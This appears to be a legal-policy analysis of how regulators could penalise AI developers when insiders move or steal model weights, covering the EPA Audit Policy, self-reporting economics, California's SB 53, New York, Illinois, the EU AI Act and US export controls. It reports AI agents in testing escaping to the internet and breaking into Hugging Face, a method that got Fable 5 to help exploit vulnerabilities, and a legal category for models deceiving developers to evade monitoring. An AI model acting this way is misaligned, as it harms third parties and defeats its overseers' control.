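The EPA offers the biggest discount of the three. The discount applies to the part of a penalty that reflects the violation's seriousness, or "gravity". Under EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), usually called the Audit Policy, a company that meets nine conditions pays none of the gravity part, and one that meets all of them except systematic discovery pays a quarter of it. The agency can still collect whatever the company gained by the violation, so that companies that delay spending on compliance gain no financial advantage over those that paid on time. The EPA still applies these terms and now takes most disclosures through an online portal.

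The conditions are:

1. The company found the violation systematically, through an audit or a compliance management system.
2. It found the violation voluntarily, not through monitoring or auditing that the law required.
3. It told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if another law sets a shorter deadline.
4. It acted before a government investigation, an outside complaint or a whistleblower's report.
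5. It corrected the violation and repaired any harm, normally within 60 days.
6. It agreed to take steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at that site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's sites in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious actual harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or settlement.
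9. The company cooperated.

If the imaginary regulator in Version A adopted this policy, the company's audit would count as systematic discovery. The eighth condition, which excludes violations that cause serious harm or danger, would probably also be met because nothing leaked. (In 2000 the EPA said it had never refused credit on those grounds.) The developer would then owe at most the value of finishing an experiment sooner.

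The EPA's 21-day deadline suits insider violations poorly, because it starts running as soon as *any* employee has good objective grounds to suspect a violation. The engineer knew on the first day what she had done. If she also had reason to think it broke a legal duty, on a literal reading the deadline passed 19 days before the audit found anything. The EPA can accept late disclosures in exceptional cases, but a policy for insider violations would work better if the 21 days started when somebody other than the violator learned of the breach.

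### When does reporting pay?

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement. A company that reports pays a reduced sanction *r* for certain. A company that stays silent pays the full sanction *S* only if the authority finds out, which happens with probability *p*. If it cares only about the average cost, it reports when

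*r* ≤ *p* × *S*, or equivalently *p* ≥ *r* / *S*.

In the OFAC example, *r* is $75,000 and *S* is $200,000, so the company reports if it puts its chance of being caught at 37.5 per cent or more. In an egregious case, *r* is $188,850 and *S* is $377,700, which raises the threshold to 50 per cent. If the company expects to get the full 40 per cent cut for cooperating after it is caught, *S* falls to $120,000 in the ordinary case and the threshold is 62.5 per cent.

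Those are high thresholds for a breach that only the company's own logs record. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, the $200,000 penalty has an expected cost of $20,000, so OFAC would have to offer a 90 per cent discount to make reporting worthwhile. The threat of prosecution can make a smaller discount sufficient. At the same 10 per cent chance, a company would report and accept the $75,000 penalty if being caught would also cost it $550,000 or more in criminal fines, legal fees and lost business. BIS's practice of penalising deliberate silence also strengthens the incentive to report, by raising *S*.

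Kaplow and Shavell argue that self-reporting saves the authority money, because it doesn't have to detect those who report, and reduces the risk violators bear, because they exchange an uncertain sanction for a certain one. The discount need not weaken deterrence if *r* is only just below *p* × *S*, because a company deciding whether to break the rule then faces almost the same expected cost as before. A more generous discount makes breaking the rule cheaper. On the OFAC figures, if the chance of detection were 60 per cent, a company that stayed silent would pay $120,000 on average, but it could plan to break the rule, confess and pay $75,000.

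The probability of detection depends on how hard the authority looks. The EPA's *Reinforcing a Compliance First Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities* (December 2025) tells staff to put timely compliance first in all enforcement work. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Shift to Prioritize Compliance Seen Easing Enforcement Focus* (2025) reports that some environmental advocates expect more pollution if companies conclude that the agency has stopped pursuing offenders aggressively, while lawyers said that enforcement would not necessarily fall. If companies do come to that conclusion about the agency, they have less reason to report their own violations under the Audit Policy, even though its terms are the same.

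The basic model has one decision-maker, who both breaks the rule and decides whether to report. In Version A, the engineer breaks the rule and her employer decides whether to report it. Angelucci and Han model this situation and find that the best policy for the authority is to partly reduce the sanction for employers who report their employees, while punishing those employees in full. Employers then have a reason to report, and an employee tempted to break the rule faces a higher expected sanction. The result supports a discount for the developer in Version A, though not necessarily a complete waiver.

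### Do disclosure programmes improve compliance?

The best evidence comes from *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), which studied companies that reported their own environmental violations under the EPA's programme. It found that regulators took a self-report as a sign that a company was policing itself well, and moved enforcement resources elsewhere. The lighter scrutiny seemed justified, because companies that disclosed and committed to self-policing went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. This suggests they were not confessing to small violations to keep inspectors away from large ones.

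In the 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short found that abnormal events that released toxic pollution declined on average at facilities that had committed to police themselves. The effect was strong among facilities with clean past records, but they found no evidence of it among those with more problematic ones. Companies also chose whether to disclose, so some of the improvement may reflect how the companies that volunteered were managed.

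I expect the result to apply only partly to AI developers, because a new regulator would have no compliance records for telling the two groups apart.

The number of disclosures is weaker evidence, because companies can use a programme without complying better. By October 1999 about 670 organisations had used the Audit Policy to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the number had risen every year. In export controls, BIS introduced a fast track that resolved most minor disclosures within 60 days, but it then saw no material change in how many it received, according to WTTL's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy*, a trade press report.

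### When the law already requires a report

Frontier AI laws require developers to report some incidents, which makes it awkward to reward them for reporting voluntarily. The EPA handles this problem by requiring the discovery to be voluntary, rather than the report. A company can earn the full penalty reduction for a violation it finds through an optional audit, even if the law then required it to report the violation, as long as it met the legal deadline. It can't earn the full reduction if it finds the violation through legally required monitoring.

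The EPA's penalty discount excludes violations discovered through procedures that a statute, regulation, permit, order or consent agreement requires. If an AI developer promises regular security audits in its frontier AI framework, and a statute obliges it to follow the framework, a regulator could say that the law required the audits. The developer would then lose the discount because it had made a binding promise to conduct them. A legislature that copied the EPA's rule would have to state expressly whether violations found in such audits qualify for the discount.

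Under OFAC's definition, a voluntary self-disclosure must be self-initiated, so one made at an agency's suggestion or order does not qualify. The definition does not expressly address whether a general statutory duty to report also disqualifies a disclosure. A disclosure is also too late once *any* government agency has discovered the violation. Suppose a developer reports stolen weights to a state authority on Monday, as state law requires, and tells OFAC on Friday that the thief was a sanctioned company. The state already knew about the theft, so the Friday disclosure may come too late. OFAC can treat a report to another agency as a voluntary self-disclosure if that agency considers it one, but a state authority may not consider a compulsory report voluntary. Notifying both on the same day is safer.

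A legislature could instead drop the discount and add a penalty for failing to report. If a company pays the full *S* when it reports, and *S* plus an extra penalty *F* when the authority catches a violation it didn't report, then it reports when *S* ≤ *p* × (*S* + *F*), where *p* is the chance of detection. With *S* at $200,000 and *p* at 10 per cent, *F* has to be at least $1.8 million, or nine times the penalty for the violation itself. By comparison, OFAC's maximum penalty for filing a required report more than 30 days late is $7,104, with additional charges if the report concerns blocked assets. If the penalty for not reporting is small, a duty to report will mostly produce reports from companies that would have reported anyway.

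### Can the authority use the report as evidence?

The EPA can generally obtain a company's environmental audit report, but it promises not to request or use one to start a civil or criminal investigation. If it has independent reason to believe that a violation occurred, it may seek any relevant information. It may also ask for the report to check whether the company qualifies for a reduced penalty for reporting its own violation. The agency strongly opposes state laws that make these audits privileged, which prevent the government from obtaining them or using them as evidence. It argued in 2000 that such laws hide wrongdoing, and noted that federal courts had unanimously refused to recognise the privilege in government investigations.

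OFAC requires a disclosure detailed enough to give a complete understanding of the violation, and it does not promise in its guidelines to keep the disclosure out of a penalty case. In hearings covered by its procedural rules, an administrative law judge must admit any relevant and material evidence, and the fact that evidence is hearsay affects only its weight. A company can ask for an order keeping confidential information from the public, which would matter to a developer whose report describes a weakness it has not yet fixed everywhere.

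The developer in Version A would therefore hand over most of the evidence against it, including the logs that show when the engineer disabled the limit and the audit that shows how long nobody noticed. A frontier AI law could restrict the use of compulsory incident reports in penalty cases but still let the authority prove the same facts from other evidence. Without such a restriction, a developer's lawyers have good reason to keep the report as short as the law allows, which makes it less useful to an authority checking whether other developers have the same weakness.

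## What can the laws written for AI developers penalise today?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for developers of the most capable AI models, and the European Union regulates these developers under its AI Act. All four laws provide for fines that can apply to a security lapse. The state laws share most of their wording, so much of what is true of California's, in force since January 2026, is also true of the other two.

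### Who is covered by SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting companies under common control.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents, and it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But its civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with a covered model and $400 million in revenue could conceal an incident and owe no civil penalty under the law. Legislators wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but revenue is an imperfect way to identify them, because a well-funded newcomer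 can train a leading model before it has sold much. The invented developer in Versions A and B is assumed to be a large frontier developer.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model, including its *storage* of the model, will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

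### The developer writes its own standard

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer secures unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Internal parties include employees, such as an engineer who moves weights to an unapproved server.

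The word "unreleased" leaves some doubt, because the public can use many models through a website even though their weights have never left the developer's systems. SB 53 has a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available to others, which suggests that weights stay unreleased until the developer hands them over. On that reading, the framework has to cover the developer's commercial models as well as its experiments.

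SB 53 does not set a minimum level of security. It doesn't require two people to approve a transfer or put a cap on outgoing data. Instead, the state can seek a penalty if a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so the outcome depends on what the developer chose to promise. Here are three invented promises, applied to Version A:

| Wording in the framework | Result in Version A |
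|---|---|
| "We protect model weights with appropriate security measures." | Probably no breach. The company had a limit on outgoing data, and its audit found the problem. |
| "We limit outgoing data on every system that holds unreleased weights." | Probably a breach, because the limit was off on one such system. |
| "Unreleased weights stay on approved servers, and no employee can move them alone." | A breach on the first day. |

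The company with the most demanding policy is the easiest to fine, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording. A developer that has already published specific commitments can replace them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. However, rewriting the framework after the audit would not undo an earlier breach.

The attorney general can, however, seek a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant" document, and a framework that ignores insiders would not comply. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" the subject, and a sentence or two might be enough. The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about following its framework.

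Developers may redact the published framework to protect their cybersecurity. They must describe the kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years. The most specific promises about model weights are likely to be in the redacted parts. Those parts probably bind the developer too, because it must comply with the framework, not just the published extract. But the attorney general would have to obtain them before enforcing them.

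SB 53 doesn't require intent or carelessness for this penalty. It has a defence for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but no equivalent for breaking the framework. The attorney general could therefore bring a case over Version A without proving that any manager knew about the transfer, though the company might reply that it followed the framework and only the engineer broke it. SB 53 also comes close to the fix suggested in *McLaughlin*, because it gives the company's written plan legal force, but it doesn't require the company to tell its engineers that the plan has this force.

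### No duty to report a theft until it causes an injury

The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident to include unauthorised access to, modification of, or removal of model weights that "results in death or bodily injury". Under that heading, the theft of a complete frontier model is not reportable if nobody is killed or injured.

The other headings don't help much. One covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and another covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. The last doesn't require harm, but it covers a model's actions rather than a thief's. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

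Suppose criminals steal a model and use it to take $200 million from banks. The loss is below $1 billion and no one is injured, so the developer has nothing to report. Even a $2 billion loss might not be reportable if the criminals directed the model throughout, since the definition covers cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

When an incident does qualify, the developer must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to a "critical safety incident", and a theft of weights becomes one only after an injury. If the theft had not yet hurt anyone, a developer that learned of a planned attack with its stolen model would have no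 duty under SB 53 to warn anybody.

There is a case for a narrow reporting trigger, because reports describe weaknesses that other thieves could exploit and a small office can read only so many. But a developer can't recall a stolen copy, so a warning is most useful straight after the theft, while hospitals and banks can still prepare. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a broader definition that includes thefts causing damage to or loss of property. It is unclear why legislators did not use that definition for the reporting duty as well.

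SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it does not stop the attorney general from using one in a penalty case. A report about an injury caused by stolen weights could therefore lead to a case against the developer for breaking its framework. If a court imposed the full $1 million for the breach and another $1 million for failing to report, a company seeking only to minimise its average penalty would report if it thought it had at least a 50 per cent chance of being caught otherwise.

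### Versions A and B under California law

In Version A, the developer has no duty to tell the state anything, but it faces a penalty if the engineer's transfer broke the framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it, by suing. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports but cannot fine anyone.

The attorney general might count disabling the limit, moving the weights and leaving a second copy in place as three violations, for a maximum of $3 million. The company would argue that they were a single event. SB 53 doesn't define a violation, and it has no rule like the NRC's on daily penalties.

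SB 53 lists only one factor for setting the amount of the penalty, "the severity of the violation". It omits intent, past violations, self-discovery and prompt correction. A judge could decide that a deliberate breach is more severe, or that a breach with no leak is minor whatever the engineer intended. Under rules like the NRC's, a developer that found and thoroughly corrected the breach would normally pay nothing. A California developer could ask for the same leniency but would have no rule to rely on.

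SB 53 also offers no reduced penalty for voluntary disclosure. Without one, a company that considers only its expected costs would report a violation only if it were certain to be caught. The attorney general may well go easier on a company that comes forward, but the company would have no guarantee of that when it handed over its logs.

The developer could also be penalised for its public statements. If it declared on day 20 that it was following its framework, the good-faith defence would probably protect it, because it did not yet know what the engineer had done. The same statement on day 50, after the audit, could bring another penalty of up to $1 million.

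In Version B, the maximum is still $1 million per violation, though the severity would justify a penalty near that amount. If the competitor only builds products with the weights, nobody is hurt and the theft never becomes reportable. The attorney general might first learn of it from a criminal prosecution or a lawsuit between the two companies.

### What legislators cut from SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger predecessor to SB 53, in 2024. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Before passing SB 53, legislators cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protection.

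The second cut may matter more for insider violations. A company has no duty to report Version A, and SB 53 doesn't provide for inspections, so the attorney general relies heavily on people inside the company to report it. The law now protects only "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security analyst whose job is to stop weight theft should qualify. The engineer's colleague on the research team might not, although California's general whistleblower law still applies to employees outside the definition. This chapter doesn't protect a contractor who monitors the logs, because a contractor is not an employee. Contractors often have sensitive access, as in the reported Mythos Preview incident.

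The protection for covered employees is fairly strong. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a covered employee sues and shows that raising a concern contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

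### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter. The original text, from the New York State Senate, treated the theft of weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Under that test, Version B could well have been reportable, depending on what the stolen model could do.

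Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed those changes on March 27, 2026, according to a law firm's note, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that the changes cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also replaced the test for theft with California's, so a stolen model is reportable only after death or bodily injury.

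The amended act is still tougher than SB 53 in some ways. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the security of unreleased weights, which makes a one-line promise harder to defend. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and could require developers to send it their frameworks or provide more information after an incident.

A large developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file with that office to develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The office can itself fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing, after notice and a hearing. The requirement is only a little like a licence, because the statement mostly covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and the New York State Senate bill does not let the office refuse a filing because the developer's security is poor.

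One clause that could matter in insider cases preserves a developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. In Version B, the developer would certainly blame the engineer. But I doubt the clause would defeat a case for breaking the framework, because it concerns responsibility for harm, and the penalty for breaking the framework does not depend on harm.

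Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Its law copies the narrow test for theft. It also makes Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives January 1, 2027 as the law's start date, with audits starting a year later.

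| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow a framework starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after there is reason to believe it occurred | 72 hours after there is reason to believe it occurred |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
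| Maximum for three violations | $3 million | $7 million | $7 million |

The $7 million figure assumes that a court would treat the second and third violations in a single lawsuit as later violations. The laws don't specify whether courts should do this, or whether a later violation has to resemble the earlier one. They also set no look-back period, so a minor paperwork failure could raise the maximum penalty for a security breach many years later.

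The audit could change the result in Version A. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones. It must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material departure from the law's requirements, which include following the framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions, and send a copy to the attorney general. If the auditor considered the engineer's transfer material, the attorney general, who can sue, would learn of it without a leak, an injury or a whistleblower. If the auditor considered it an isolated lapse by a company that had "substantially complied", the report might not mention it. An identical breach in 2027 would not violate the framework duty, because that duty will not have started.

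Illinois also requires developers to report incidents to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general, who can seek a penalty from them.

### The European Union's AI Act

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, whatever the provider has promised. A vague security policy therefore gives a developer less protection from penalties in Europe than in California. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

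"Adequate" is also vague, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes it more specific for companies that choose to sign. Signatories set a security goal that covers insiders as well as outside attackers. The measures include background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access to unreleased weights. Signatories also undertake to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. Version B would count as such a breach on the day the company discovered the theft, even if the weights were never used to harm anyone. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that its security is adequate.

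Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if it finds that the provider broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". The Commission sets the amount according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and takes into account commitments the provider made under the Code. The provider can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

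This fault requirement makes the outcome of Version A harder to predict than it is under SB 53. The engineer acted intentionally, but the Commission has to establish the *provider's* fault. If her intent doesn't count as the company's, the Commission has to show that the company was negligent. A system that let one engineer switch off the limit, and that nobody checked for 40 days, would be good evidence of negligence. The company would have a much better defence if it had required two approvals and the engineer had forged the second.

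The Act regulates models that a provider places on the EU market, so it might not cover a purely internal experiment. State laws that expressly protect unreleased weights are clearer on this point.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the security duty to new models from August 2, 2025, and allowed fines under Article 101 from August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

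### Penalties so far and the federal challenge

By early December 2026 there was no sign that any of these laws had produced a penalty. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, and the Commission had had the power to fine for at most four months. SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, but California relied on older laws in its first big case against a frontier developer.

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July attack in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The omission is a little surprising because the complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its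 safeguards and broke its own internal policies. Such conduct could violate SB 53 if the policies were part of OpenAI's frontier AI framework and the statements concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with that framework.

The remedies may explain the choice. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty, whereas the state is also asking the court for injunctions and for any profits OpenAI gained from the alleged misconduct. The penalties it seeks are small, at $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be much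 larger if the state also counted misleading statements.

No court has ruled on the claims. In October, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had strengthened its safeguards, notified the affected organisations and published its findings. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, an attorney general without inspectors could struggle to prove what happened inside a developer even after a public incident. Version A would be much less visible than such an incident.

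On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order can't override a state statute without a court ruling or an act of Congress, and in November 2026 the proposed federal rules for frontier developers were still bills. New York and Illinois went ahead with their laws after the order, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that the three states had in effect created a national framework without federal action.

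SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The Office of Emergency Services can also let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reports instead of California's. A developer that chose the federal rule and then broke it would still be violating SB 53.

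## Can a developer without a licence be fined under laws written for other purposes?

A developer without a licence can be fined under a law that applies to everyone, such as US export law. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section on export controls makes it unlawful for any "person" to violate the Export Control Reform Act, the regulations under it or a Commerce Department order. After a hearing, the department can fine violators, even if they have never held an export licence. The typical offence is exporting something without a required licence.

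It is less clear whether such a law covers a failure to guard model weights. Export controls come closest to doing so, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used them against a frontier model for the first time. A developer can also be penalised under consumer protection law, securities law or the law on false claims against the government, but mainly for untrue statements about its security.

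### What a licence adds

The NRC can threaten to withdraw a plant's licence, but licensing also helps it act before anything goes wrong. Its inspectors can visit a plant without suspecting a violation, and an operator that drops a security measure required by its licence is in breach even if no intruder gets in. If an AI developer has no licence, an authority has to learn of a lapse some other way and then find a rule that the developer broke.

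The Commerce Department can issue subpoenas and demand records from anyone subject to the export act. These powers help once investigators suspect a violation, but the act penalises unauthorised exports rather than weak security. A developer could keep its weights on an unlocked laptop in California without breaking an export rule, as long as the laptop stayed in the country and no foreign national looked at the files.

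The nearest equivalent to withdrawing a licence is an order denying export privileges. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*, the bureau can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days without first hearing the company, and can generally renew it. While the order lasts, the company cannot take part in any transaction subject to the export regulations, and nobody else may deal with it in one. A developer that ships US chips to data centres abroad might fear such an order more than a fine. But the bureau uses these orders to prevent an imminent or ongoing export violation, so a bad security audit alone would not justify one.

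### The letter to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses such letters to impose a licence requirement on a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect. The letter required a licence to export either model to any country and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

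According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the requirement covered sending the models abroad, moving them between or within foreign countries, and "deemed exports". A deemed export happens when someone releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as a shipment to that person's home country. A foreign person here is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

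Anthropic therefore needed a licence before an engineer on a work visa in California could use a model she had helped build. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirms that the letter applied to the company's foreign employees in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that customers could face the same problem with their foreign employees and contractors.

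The dispute behind the letter was over a way around Fable's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found, not over stolen weights. The method led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that the flaw could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

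Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, but again only for Mythos 5. They had to wait four more days to use the other version, which had more safeguards.

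Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that the models no longer needed a licence, even for deemed exports. DW reports that he acted after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security problems. Anthropic also publicly committed to giving the government early access to its most capable models and to reporting significant jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards.

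These promises resemble licence conditions, but there is no obvious fine for breaking them. However, the export act requires a company that has made a representation to the Commerce Department about an order to tell the department in writing as soon as its intentions materially change. If Anthropic dropped a promise it had made about the June 12 letter without telling the department, the failure to notify might be a violation even if breaking the promise was not. Anthropic could argue that the duty ended when Lutnick withdrew the letter.

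The shutdown probably cost Anthropic far more than the maximum fine for a single violation, and the government did not have to allege that the company had broken any rule. This suggests that a licence requirement can put more pressure on a developer than a penalty can. Such a requirement is also hard to use in proportion to the problem. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has neither a trusted process for judging the security risks of frontier models nor proportionate remedies for any risks it finds.

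### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

A fine for violating the letter would have been legally sound only if the letter was. Lutnick relied on a section of the export act about emerging technology and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the regulation an odd choice because it concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the letter also applied to Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern, but say a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person on these grounds has no precedent.

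In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that the act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. If it had not, they asked what allowed it to skip those steps.

Another objection concerns ordinary users, who receive answers from Fable but never see the weights. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS did not yet have this power.

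The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through "distillation", which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to reconstructing source code from a finished program. That is also possible but laborious, and the export rules don't treat giving someone the finished program as a deemed export.

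Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and on this view the prudent course is to stop a release first and settle the technical argument later. A court may never decide the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the directive set aside, according to The Next Web (2026) and Mayer Brown. Lutnick withdrew the letter a week later, so the court may have had nothing left to set aside.

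The government's position is stronger for model weights. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release. A developer whose employee moved the weights could not rely on the argument about remote users. It could still object that the department had skipped required steps or used a regulation meant for particular countries. It could also point out, as Mayer Brown does, that the regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some item, and that Lutnick's letter did not name the item.

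### An insider's transfer while the letter applied

BIS's maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A criminal conviction under the export act requires a wilful violation, but its civil penalty provision doesn't mention intent.

If the developer in Version A had received the same letter about its own model, the outcome would have depended on where the unapproved server was and who opened the files.

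| What happened to the copied weights? | Result while the letter applied |
|---|---|
| They went to a US server, and only US citizens opened them | No export and no penalty |
| They went to a US server, and a colleague on a work visa could have opened them but didn't | Probably no violation |
| They went to a US server, and that colleague opened them | Probably a deemed export |
| They went to a US server, and the engineer is herself on a work visa | Probably a deemed export if she opened them |
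| They went to a server in Ireland | An export, whoever opened them |

The last result follows from *§ 734.13 Export*, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that counts any transmission out of the United States, "in any manner", as an export. The cases inside the country depend on whether the weights were "released". BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, so a file that nobody opened for 40 days would probably not count. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* requires anyone whose act causes a release, to themselves or another person, to have the same permission as an exporter, which is why the engineer's own visa matters.

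The developer could also argue that the deemed export rule doesn't apply to the cases on US soil. The rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. Weights resemble object code because they are numbers that a computer uses and nobody can read. If a court treated them as object code, only the transfer to Ireland would be a violation.

The company's liability would also depend on its part in the transfer. The act applies to anyone who commits, causes or permits a violation. A company that forgot to remove foreign employees' access after receiving the letter might well have permitted their use of the weights. It is harder to argue that a company permitted a transfer that its rules prohibited and its controls should have stopped. If five foreign colleagues had opened the files and BIS counted five violations, the maximum penalty would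 be about $1.9 million.

None of these results depends on whether the engineer switched off the limit on outgoing data. Under export law, a careful company where one foreign employee accessed the wrong folder could owe more in penalties than a careless company with only American employees.

Version B shows the same mismatch. If the competitor was a US company and only US citizens handled the weights, there would be no export violation, even though the developer had lost its model for good. If the competitor was in London, the engineer exported the weights when she took them there, and BIS could fine the developer only if it had caused or permitted the export.

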